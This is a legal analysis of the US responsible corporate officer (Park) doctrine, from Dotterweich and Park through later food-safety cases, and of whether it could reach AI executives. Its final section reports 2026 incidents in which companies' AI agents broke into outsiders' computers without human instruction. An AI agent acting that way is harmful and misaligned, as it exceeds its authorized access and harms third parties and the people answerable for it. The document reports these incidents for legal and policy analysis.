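# The responsible corporate officer doctrine and its application to AI company executives

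## What the Supreme Court decided in Dotterweich and Park

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a US court can convict a company officer of an offense the officer neither took part in nor knew about, if the officer had the authority to prevent or correct it. Lawyers also call it the Park doctrine. It comes from two Supreme Court cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), both brought under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 (FDCA). It is the obvious American precedent for proposals to hold AI company leaders personally liable for safety failures.

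### Crimes without a guilty mind

Most crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. Depending on the crime, mens rea may mean intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Justice Robert Jackson explained this rule in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a hunter, had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them. He thought the government had abandoned them, but the trial judge told the jury that this was no defense. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Jackson wrote that a crime generally needs "an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand", and that if a theft statute doesn't mention intent, courts assume Congress still meant to require it.

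In the same opinion, Jackson explained when courts assume that a crime requires no mens rea. A public welfare offense is a regulatory crime, usually with a light penalty, that protects the public from dangerous goods or activities and needs no mens rea. Legislatures created such offenses as industry put workers near powerful machines, traffic grew faster, cities became more crowded, and sellers distributed food and drugs so widely that one careless firm could hurt many people. A Connecticut court held as early as 1849 that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard without knowing that the buyer was one. Massachusetts courts applied the same rule to adulterated milk in the 1860s. The Supreme Court followed in *United States v. Balint* (1922), rejecting an objection from sellers of opium and coca derivatives that they had not been accused of knowing what the drugs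 were. *Red Sky at Morning* (2020), Kara Schwee's law journal note on officers' liability for data breaches, traces the term "public welfare offense" to a 1933 article by the legal scholar Francis Sayre.

Jackson gave several reasons why it can be acceptable to punish people who meant no harm. The injury is the same whatever the violator intended, and the accused can usually prevent it with no more care than society may reasonably expect from someone in that line of work. He also wrote that the penalties are commonly small and that a conviction does little damage to a person's reputation. These last two points seem to be as much conditions for such punishment as reasons for it, and judges had worried about them before. In 1918 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, upheld moderate fines for unintended violations of a labor law but expressly left open whether the state could imprison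 anyone for such violations. Jackson declined to draw a precise line between crimes that require a mental element and crimes that do not.

### The food and drug misdemeanor

The FDCA offense is a public welfare offense. Section 301, now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, prohibits a long list of acts "and the causing thereof". Two of these acts are relevant here. Paragraph (a) prohibits introducing into interstate commerce any food, drug or similar product that is adulterated or misbranded. Paragraph (k) prohibits doing anything to these products, while holding them for sale after interstate shipment, that makes them adulterated or misbranded.

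Both terms have broad definitions. A drug is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading in any particular. Food is adulterated if it was held in insanitary conditions where filth *may* have contaminated it, so prosecutors need not show that anyone fell ill or even that the food was dirty. Under section 303, any person who violates section 301 faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

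Neither paragraph mentions a state of mind, and the omission appears deliberate, since Congress wrote "knowing" or "knowing and willful" elsewhere in the same list. Section 303 also raises the maximum penalty to three years in prison and a $10,000 fine for someone who has a previous conviction or who acts with intent to defraud or mislead. The increase for intent would be hard to explain if the basic offense already required it. The Ninth Circuit read the text the same way in *United States v. Marschall* (2023), which concerned a naturopath who sold a garlic product and a plant starch as a treatment for viral infections. The court found the omission "hardly surprising" because the government also enforces these prohibitions through civil injunctions and seizures of goods.

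The Act makes one exception for good faith, which became very important in Dotterweich in 1943. A seller who receives goods in good faith, with a signed guaranty from a US supplier that they comply with the Act, does not face the misdemeanor penalties for shipping them.

### Dotterweich: who counts as responsible

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, a New York firm that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. The case concerned two bottles, each mailed to fill an order from a physician in another state. According to the appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co* (Judge Swan, 1942), the first, shipped in October 1939, held cascara tablets made to an outdated formula that included strychnine, which the official formulary had dropped that January. The second, shipped in January 1940, held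 digitalis tablets with less than half the potency on the label. Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment, but he ran the business and had given employees general instructions to fill physicians' orders.

The jury considered two counts of misbranding and one of adulteration. Prosecutors had dropped several others, including charges over a pituitary solution, according to the Food and Drug Administration's notice of the judgment, *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets*. The jury convicted Dotterweich on all three counts but could not agree on a verdict for the company, a result that Swan called unexplainable. The judge fined Dotterweich $500 per count, suspended payment on two counts, and added 60 days' probation.

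Lerner (2017), in *The Trial of Joseph Dotterweich*, found that the prosecutors never tried to prove that the company was negligent, or that Dotterweich was negligent in supervising its staff. The court stopped the defense lawyer almost every time he tried to raise good faith, although the judge conceded that the theory of liability seemed bizarre and unfair. Lerner calls the result "strict liability for a strict liability offense". Strict liability is liability without proof of a guilty mind or of carelessness, and here it applied both to the offense involving the bad bottle and to Dotterweich's responsibility for that offense as the man in charge.

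The appeals court reversed the conviction by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that only the dealer, here the corporation, would ever obtain a guaranty under the guaranty clause, so Congress must have meant only the dealer to bear the criminal risk. It also reasoned that if "any person" included the general manager, it included the shipping clerk who packed the bottle, since the statute did not separate employees by rank. Swan, who wrote the opinion, disagreed with the majority on this second point and would have trusted prosecutors and juries not to charge or convict clerks.

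The Supreme Court restored the conviction on November 22, 1943, by five votes to four. The charges rested on the 1938 Act, as Justice Felix Frankfurter stated at the start of the majority opinion in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), though some summaries of the case wrongly say that Dotterweich violated the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The majority used the older law only as evidence of what Congress had wanted in 1938.

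Frankfurter reasoned that food and drug laws protect people who, in an industrial economy, cannot protect themselves, and that such laws allow conviction without "awareness of some wrongdoing". A corporation can act only through individuals, and by long tradition everyone responsible for a misdemeanor is equally guilty of it. Congress had passed the 1938 Act to toughen the 1906 one, and if only companies could be guilty, a firm in an illicit trade could treat its fines as a license fee. He concluded that the offense extends to everyone who has a "responsible share" in carrying out the forbidden transaction, in this case shipping the two bottles.

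Frankfurter admitted that this could be hard on people who had no idea that anything was wrong. But he said that somebody has to carry the risk, and that Congress had preferred to put it on those who could at least have learned the rules before joining the trade, rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless". He refused to define which employees have a responsible share, or even to give examples, because he thought the attempt "too treacherous". He left the matter to the good sense of prosecutors, the guidance of trial judges and the judgment of juries. This may protect the shipping clerk in practice, but it gives the clerk no rule to rely on.

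Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, started from the principle that guilt is personal. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments, and Murphy would not let a court convict someone because of his job title unless Congress had clearly authorized it. The drafting history supported him. Early versions of the 1938 bill had a clause making officers liable if they "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts, and the Senate report on it explained that the clause would not reach officers who merely assigned lawful work that subordinates then carried out unlawfully. Dotterweich looks very much like such an officer. Congress then deleted the clause altogether. Frankfurter attributed the changes in wording since 1906 to brevity and good drafting, which is a weaker explanation than Murphy's, though it fits better with Congress's stated aim of stiffening the penalties.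 Murphy objected to the Court filling a gap in the statute. He accepted that Congress can define crimes and specify the offenders, so a statute that expressly named officers would meet most of his dissent.

### Park: what a responsible officer must do

*Dotterweich* settled that officers could be guilty but left open what, if anything, an officer had to have done wrong. The appeals courts came to disagree on that question, and it returned to the Supreme Court in *Park*, which involved a much larger company. Acme Markets was a national food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. Its president, John Park, worked at its headquarters in Philadelphia.

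According to Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion in *United States v. Park* (1975), the FDA wrote to Park in April 1970 about a rodent infestation at Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In November and December 1971, inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings, gaps under the doors and a hole chewed in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned that March, they found improvements, but also continuing rodent activity and more contaminated food. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts under paragraph (k), four for the first Baltimore inspection and one for the second. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial.

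Park, the only defense witness, testified that he delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates", and that after the January letter the company's legal vice president had assured him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would take corrective action. He said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. On cross-examination he conceded that his company-wide responsibilities included sanitation, that largely the same people handled it in both cities, and that the Baltimore problem showed the system "wasn't working perfectly". The judge told the jurors that the issue was whether Park "had a position of authority and responsibility in the situation", and that his being president did not by itself require a guilty verdict. They convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $50 for each, or $250 in all.

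The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that the jury could not convict Park without finding some "wrongful action" by him, such as gross negligence. On June 9, 1975, the Supreme Court disagreed, six votes to three. Burger held that the Act requires responsible officers to seek out and remedy violations when they occur and, primarily, to put measures in place that will ensure violations do not occur. He acknowledged that these demands were "perhaps onerous" but said the public may fairly make them of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. He also noted that in 1948 the Senate had voted to confine the crime to willful or grossly negligent violations, and that the conference committee had removed that change.

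Burger wrote that the Act demands "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but does not require what is "objectively impossible". The Court took this limit, known as the powerlessness defense, from *United States v. Wiesenfeld Warehouse Company*, another case about a rodent-infested building. A Florida storage firm had argued that the nature of its business left it powerless to keep pests out, however much care it took, and Justice Potter Stewart (1964) replied that the firm could raise the point at trial. Under *Park*, the defendant must present some evidence of powerlessness. The prosecution then still has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent or correct the violation.

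Park never asked for a jury instruction on this, and Burger doubted that the size of Acme would have saved him. Even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 stores, he might still be able to secure elementary cleanliness in 16 warehouses. The appeals court had thought the Philadelphia letter unfairly prejudicial, but Burger considered it proper rebuttal because it showed that Park had reason to distrust his system of delegation before inspectors reached Baltimore. Knowledge is not part of the offense, but the officer in the leading case had been warned about a similar failure before the conditions behind the first four counts came to light, and about Baltimore itself before those behind the fifth.

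Stewart dissented, joined by Justices Thurgood Marshall and Lewis Powell, on narrower grounds than Murphy's. He accepted *Dotterweich* and even most of Burger's opinion, which he read as describing negligence, meaning a failure to take the care that the job required. But the judge had told the jurors to convict if Park was responsible, without mentioning care or explaining what "responsible" meant. In Stewart's view, this amounted to telling them, "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty." He granted that the fine was trivial, but a first offender convicted under the same instruction could be imprisoned for a year and a repeat offender for three.

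Stewart seems to have the better argument about the jury instruction, and Burger conceded that a more precise one would have been preferable. It is harder to settle whether *Park* set a negligence rule. Burger wrote that responsibility for a violation "imports some measure of blameworthiness". But ordinary negligence excuses a person who took reasonable care, and the only excuse Burger allowed was that preventing the violation was impossible. The standard he described is therefore stricter than negligence, though it does not make officers guilty because of their job title alone.

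State courts often use a three-part version, which Schwee sets out: a position with influence over company policies or activities, a link between that position and the violation, and action or inaction that facilitated it. The Supreme Court's own test is more exact about power and about the defense. It requires no proof that the officer took part in the violation, knew of it or intended it, and it has these elements:

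1. An underlying offense. Someone acting for the company violated the statute. In both cases the violation itself needed no mens rea.
2. Responsibility and authority. The officer's position carried both over the activity in which the violation arose. A title alone is not enough.
3. Power. That authority was sufficient to prevent the violation in the first place or to correct it promptly.
4. Failure. The officer did not prevent or promptly correct it.
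5. No successful powerlessness defense. If the officer offers evidence that even the highest standard of foresight and vigilance could not have prevented or corrected the violation, the prosecution must prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt.

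## How far the doctrine reaches, and where it stops

Courts have never fully settled what an officer like Park is guilty of. One view is that the liability is vicarious, so the officer answers for a subordinate's violation because of the relationship between them. The other is that officers are liable for their own failure to prevent a violation when they had the power to do so. People who take this second view disagree about how bad the failure must be. Some would require negligence, so an officer who took reasonable care would not be liable. Others think any preventable violation is enough. The FDA takes this stricter view in its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), telling staff that a conviction requires no proof of intent or even negligence.

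The disagreement matters most when prison is a possible sentence. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held in 1999 that due process forbids imprisoning someone solely for a "responsible relation" to another person's offense. The highest courts of Georgia, Minnesota and Pennsylvania had already reached similar conclusions. Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison, so the Supreme Court never had to decide the question.

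### Prison for two egg executives

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) describes how some salmonella tests of the hens and barns came back positive in 2006 and positive results became more frequent through the fall of 2010. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, after a restaurant that bought them had an outbreak. That sample was negative. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice. They hired the same consultants for Iowa but did not carry out all the recommendations.

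The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. Inspectors who visited the Iowa farms that August found live and dead rodents, and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Investigators later learned that employees had falsified safety records and bribed a federal inspector to release eggs that had failed quality standards.

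The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanor. Each DeCoster pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor as a responsible corporate officer. They admitted that they had the authority to detect and stop sales of contaminated eggs, but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew. The sentencing judge accepted this but also found that the DeCosters had ignored the positive barn tests and had known that employees deceived and bribed inspectors. He fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

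The DeCosters were guilty on either view of the doctrine, so their appeal concerned the sentence. They argued that due process does not allow prison for people who did nothing wrong themselves and did not know about the salmonella. The appeals court upheld the sentences two to one, but the three judges did not agree on much.

Judge Diana Murphy, who wrote the main opinion, denied that the liability was vicarious. Jack had decided which barns to test, and Peter had coordinated much of the salmonella and rodent control. Both were familiar with conditions on the farms and did too little about them, which made them negligent. Murphy added that due process would allow these sentences even without a guilty mind, because three months is relatively short and a misdemeanor conviction does not gravely damage a person's reputation.

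Judge Raymond Gruender voted to uphold the sentences only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He read *Park* as requiring negligence before a court can convict an officer of a subordinate's violation. He noted that Burger had quoted Jackson's remark about reasonable care, and that the *Park* majority had not contradicted Stewart's reading of its opinion. Gruender also argued that imprisoning someone for another person's crime would raise constitutional problems, and that courts should avoid a reading of a statute that raises such problems when another reading is plausible.

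Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He thought no precedent supported prison without some measure of a guilty mind, and he doubted that the DeCosters were even negligent. Nobody at the company knew of the contamination, the federal egg safety rule took effect only in July 2010, and the company recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once the FDA alerted it.

Beam seems to be wrong about negligence. A company can be careless without breaking a specific rule, and testing the eggs only once during more than three years of positive results from the barns looks careless. But Gruender shared Beam's concern about imprisoning blameless officers, and joined Murphy's due process reasoning only to the extent that it relied on negligence. So the decision supports a fairly narrow proposition, that a court may imprison a negligent officer for a few months. No majority supported imprisoning an officer who had taken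 reasonable care.

This leaves open whether such an officer can be guilty at all. Gruender's reading seems fair, but it is hard to reconcile with Burger's impossibility standard. The best test case would be an officer who took every reasonable precaution but missed an extraordinary one that would have prevented the violation. The DeCosters were nothing like that. They asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Park*, and in 2017 the Court declined to hear the case.

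### The powerlessness defense in practice

The careful officer's best hope would be the powerlessness defense. The judge has to put that defense to the jury, and the prosecution has to disprove it, only if the officer first offers some evidence of it. Two cases that the Ninth Circuit decided on May 5, 1976, less than a year after *Park*, show how hard it is to reach that point.

In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Y. Hata & Company, Limited* (1976), birds flew in and out of a food warehouse on Maui, eating from bags of rice and leaving droppings on them. The company and its president, Minoru Hata, had known about the birds since August 1971 and had tried many devices to keep them out. By the time FDA inspectors came in May and June 1972, the company was planning to enclose the food in a huge wire cage. Hata argued that he had been powerless because the materials for the cage had not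 yet arrived from the mainland.

The court compared the defense to entrapment, where even slight evidence gets the issue to the jury, but found that Hata lacked even that. He had not seriously considered a wire cage until the spring of 1972, although it was "scarcely a novel preventive device" and someone with far less than the highest standard of foresight would have thought of one as early as August 1971. The shortage of materials in May did not excuse him, because he could have ordered them months earlier.

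The government had asked for a narrower rule, under which officers count as powerless only if they could not have prevented the violation even by suspending the company's warehousing. The court did not decide whether that rule was correct. If it is, very few chief executives of food or AI companies could use the defense, since most have the authority to stop an activity.

In the other case, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Starr* (1976), mice had moved into a California food company's warehouse after someone plowed the field next door. Dean Starr, the company's secretary-treasurer, was responsible for the warehouse. After a first inspection, a colleague reprimanded the janitor in front of the FDA inspector and ordered him to fix the problems. The janitor did nothing, and the inspector found mice again about a month later. The trial judge convicted Starr on three counts and fined him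 $200 for each.

Starr blamed the plowing for the first violation and sabotage by the janitor for the later ones. The court rejected both excuses because he should have foreseen both problems. Anyone with minimal foresight would expect rodents to flee a freshly plowed field. An officer also has a duty "to anticipate and counteract the shortcomings of delegees", and Starr admitted that he had never checked on the janitor's progress. Officers can delegate the work, but they must find out whether anyone did it.

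The defense also failed for Barry Engel, president of a New York spice company, after several FDA inspections of its warehouse led to charges over rodent contamination. In *U.S. v. Gel Spice*, the appeals court upheld the trial judge's finding that Engel had not established impossibility. The defense seems to require, roughly, an obstacle that was both unforeseeable and beyond any remedy, and none of these men faced one.

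### Offenses that require knowledge

All of these cases rest on an underlying offense that requires no mens rea. The Clean Water Act's criminal section, by contrast, punishes negligent violations with up to a year in prison and knowing violations with up to three years for a first offense. The section expressly defines "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer", the kind of clear statement that the dissenters in *Dotterweich* had wanted from Congress. This definition adds officers to the people who can commit these crimes, but it does not remove the words "negligently" and "knowingly".

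In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), the defendant, Thomas Iverson, was the founder and president of a chemical company whose employees dumped industrial waste into the sewer. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer is responsible if he has authority to control the activity that causes the pollution, even if he never uses that authority. However, the trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Iverson as a responsible officer only if he knew about the discharges, could have prevented them and failed to do so.

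The First Circuit made the same distinction more sharply in *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Company* (1991), under a hazardous waste law that punishes knowing violations. It set aside the conviction of the company's president because the jury instructions had let jurors substitute his responsibilities for proof of what he knew. When a legislature requires knowledge, the doctrine only spares prosecutors from proving that the officer took part in the violation. They still have to prove that the officer knew about it, though they can use circumstantial evidence, such as warnings the officer received.

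### Severe penalties and the presumption of mens rea

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court explained how the size of the penalty affects the presumption in *Morissette* that a crime requires mens rea. Someone had modified Staples's rifle to fire automatically, which made it illegal to possess without registration. He said he believed it fired only one shot at a time. The statute did not mention knowledge, and the maximum penalty was ten years in prison.

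The Court reversed his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew what the gun could do. Many Americans own guns lawfully, so owning one does not put a person on notice of wrongdoing the way selling opium does. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that a harsh penalty is a further reason to think Congress wanted proof of mens rea, and that felony punishment fits badly with the idea of a public welfare offense. But the Court did not adopt a firm rule that every felony requires mens rea.

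The basic food and drug misdemeanor fits this scheme fairly well, with its one-year maximum and its long history of strict liability. But its penalties can be heavier than they look. A general sentencing law now raises the $1,000 limit on fines to $100,000 for an individual when the offense does not cause a death, which is why the DeCosters could each be fined that much. A repeat offense carries up to three years in prison and counts as a felony, even if the offender meant no harm. This is close to the combination of felony punishment and strict liability that troubled the Court in *Staples*. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless upheld a repeat offender's felony conviction without requiring a guilty mind in *Marschall* (2023), although the naturopath in that case had sold the products himself.

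For convicted drug and device executives, losing their careers may be worse than the sentence. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty as responsible officers to the misdemeanor of misbranding the painkiller OxyContin. They received probation and community service and together paid $34.5 million. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, then excluded them from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs for a period it eventually set at 12 years. Those programs will not pay for goods or services that an excluded person helps to provide, so few companies in the industry can employ such a person.

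In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the law allowed HHS to exclude the three men, but that HHS had not properly explained why the exclusion should last 12 years when the statute's starting point is three. Jackson's point that such convictions do little damage to a person's reputation is hard to apply to a conviction that can keep someone out of an industry for years.

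### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

Prosecutors used the doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009). Its use later declined, and the FDA's internal procedures for such cases were dormant for years before the agency revised them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions*. Three of the best-known cases since 2000 produced only nine convictions of individuals: three Purdue executives, four from the device maker Synthes and the two DeCosters. In roughly the same period, most large Justice Department settlements with drug and device companies imposed no personal liability on executives.

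Prosecutors have also tended to choose officers who looked culpable. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007) says that the FDA had long limited the doctrine to managers who had been warned or otherwise knew of the violation, and treats the Purdue case as a departure from that practice. The Synthes executives did not admit to knowingly breaking the law, as Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) reported, but at least one of them had personally taken part in decisions to run unauthorized trials on patients, and he received nine months in prison. Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, call the Justice Department's approach cautious but still want legal protections for executives, which makes sense because an officer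 cannot enforce that caution in court.

The FDA's current criteria leave the agency a lot of freedom. Staff first consider the official's position, relationship to the violation and authority to prevent or correct it. Knowledge and participation are not necessary but may count. Staff also ask whether the violation:

- caused or could cause harm to the public
- was obvious, widespread or serious
- was part of a pattern, or followed warnings that the company ignored

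They then weigh the strength of the case and whether pursuing it is a good use of the agency's resources. The manual says that a referral may be appropriate even when some factors are absent, and that the criteria give nobody any rights.

The manual also says these prosecutions can have "a strong deterrent effect", but it offers no evidence. Daoust and Johnson's *United States v. Winslow* reports the government's reasoning that a fine on the company may not be enough to discourage similar conduct. This is plausible, and Frankfurter had the same worry. But the threat of prosecution may deter executives less if they know how rare prosecutions are. The effect would also be hard to measure, because nobody records the violations that officers prevented for fear of prosecution.

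### The 2025 executive order

President Trump's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) made it federal policy to disfavor criminal enforcement of regulations, especially for strict liability offenses. It tells agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement for those offenses instead, and says that prosecutions should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful, which is nearly the opposite of the *Park* doctrine.

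The order does not abolish the doctrine, however. It applies to regulations that carry criminal penalties, whereas the food and drug misdemeanor is in a statute, which a president cannot repeal. Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations* points out that much of the conduct prosecutors charge under the FDCA consists of breaches of detailed FDA regulations, so the order's practical effect could be wider than this distinction suggests. The order also gives defendants no enforceable rights, and a later president could withdraw it. Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025) notes that in May 2021 President Biden revoked a similar order from the first Trump administration.

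HHS responded for the FDA in June 2025 with a nonbinding policy. Before referring a case to prosecutors, the department would generally consider the harm, the defendant's potential gain, any specialized knowledge, and evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. In May 2026, it published the list of offenses that the order required (HHS, 2026). The list has 14 entries for the FDA alone. Seven are strict liability offenses, and the other seven require either intent to defraud or mislead or a previous conviction. The department promised to evaluate alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate", but it did not commit to giving up any of the seven strict liability offenses. The order strongly discourages prosecuting unlisted offenses, so including these seven helps keep them available to prosecutors.

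Executives still faced prosecution in 2025. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) lists several cases against individuals over medical devices. In the most prominent, three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics had concealed a malfunction that made its lead tests show falsely low results for thousands of children and other patients. The chief executive, Amy Winslow, pleaded guilty to selling misbranded devices with intent to mislead, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That felony depends on her own state of mind, so Daoust and Johnson's description of the case as a *Park* prosecution is misleading, at least for her. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, reported that in October 2025 she received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine. Her case fits the new policy, since the order is aimed at the punishment of people who did not know they were breaking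 the law.

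## Proposals to make AI executives personally liable

### What current law covers

Some executives who sell AI already face liability under the *Park* doctrine. The FDCA treats much of the software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. If a company sold an AI system for reading X-rays with labeling that overstated its accuracy, prosecutors could charge the chief executive with misbranding without proving that the executive knew about the overstatement. They could also charge the head of a drug company that relied on AI to check its batches and shipped a contaminated one. The offense is shipping the drug, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program missed the contamination.

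A general-purpose chatbot, however, is usually not a medical device, because its developer does not market it for medical use. The doctrine therefore does not apply to most of the business of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Three states have passed laws for frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk. The text on Counsel Stack defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so an individual is very unlikely ever to have to pay. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on civil penalties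 against large developers. Illinois's SB 315 puts similar duties on large developers and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Unlike the Clean Water Act, neither the California nor the New York law expressly covers responsible officers.

After all three states had acted, Tsetis (2026) wrote in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that nothing yet holds the leaders of AI companies personally accountable. This is slightly overstated, since executives have always been liable for crimes they commit themselves. But it is hard to find an existing crime that fits the failures people now worry about.

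In 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outsiders' computers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the reports on one of these incidents would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and that no human at these companies told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not look to the current statute for a charge.

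Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks that companies can no longer plead ignorance after the second or third such incident. Repeated incidents do seem to show that a company knows about the general risk, but they are less convincing as proof that anyone knew about a particular break-in, which is closer to what the statute requires. The *Park* doctrine would not remove the need for that proof, since it leaves such knowledge requirements in place.

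### Calls for personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis, who invests in AI companies including Anthropic, xAI, Positron AI and Lila, argues that AI leaders can make billions from risky decisions while their companies pay any penalties, which are often small relative to the companies' revenue. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and writes that being personally responsible for safety there kept him awake at night and made him worry about risks that weren't on any checklist.

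Tsetis does not name the *Park* doctrine, but dietary supplements fall under the FDCA, so the doctrine is presumably part of the law he has in mind. His proposal for AI is much milder. He would impose consequences on leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He does not want to punish executives for every failure, because nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe. He leaves others to decide whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

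Most items on this list involve knowing misconduct. Underfunding a safety team might be only negligence, but prosecutors did not have to prove even that against Dotterweich. By that standard, they could have charged Tsetis himself over a contaminated batch of supplements he had never heard about. Tsetis is now an investor, and his proposal would also put the liability on executives, not investors.

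In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026), the economist Dean Baker argues for using existing laws. He would like sensible regulation but doubts that the Trump administration would provide it or prosecute AI companies in the public interest. He therefore looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. He wants the companies and the people who run them to know that they face serious financial risk and possibly jail if they push ahead without the necessary safeguards.

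Baker gives three hypothetical disasters in which an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, falsifies clinical trial data so that regulators approve a bad drug, or ruins a bank's records. He does not say which crimes an executive would have committed in each case. A state could perhaps charge manslaughter over the traffic deaths, but it would normally have to prove that the executive was personally reckless or seriously negligent. The drug example is closest to *Park*, since a drug whose label made false claims would be misbranded. But the most likely defendants would be officers of the drug company, not of the company that made the AI.

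### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the harshest bill, S. 5493, in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

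"Any person or entity" that attempts to violate or circumvent the bans or the pause would face penalties. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as forcing a company to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business.

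Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, and using a system only inside the company counts as deployment. One of these traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Schlangen points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research, so the ban would seem to cover AI already in use.

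The bill resembles the FDCA in that prosecutors could act before anyone was hurt. It differs from *Park* in whom it covers and why they would be guilty. The words "no person" apply to engineers and investors as well as chief executives, and the ban on funding might even cover some of Tsetis's investments. Executives would be guilty because of what they had recklessly or intentionally done, and the sponsors' summary does not make them answer for violations by subordinates. Because the maximum sentence is 20 years, *Staples* suggests that courts would have required some guilty mind even if the bill had not mentioned one.

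The other main criminal proposal came from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. On September 29, 2026, he announced plans for a bill on hacking by AI agents. The next day he chaired a Senate homeland security subcommittee hearing on the subject. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the hearing as a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable.

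Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced an AI liability bill. Other Republicans seem to have been less supportive. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while the Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards and reviews.

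A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the terms of the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways:

- Operators of an AI agent would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.
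- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers for hacking offenses, including attempts and conspiracies.

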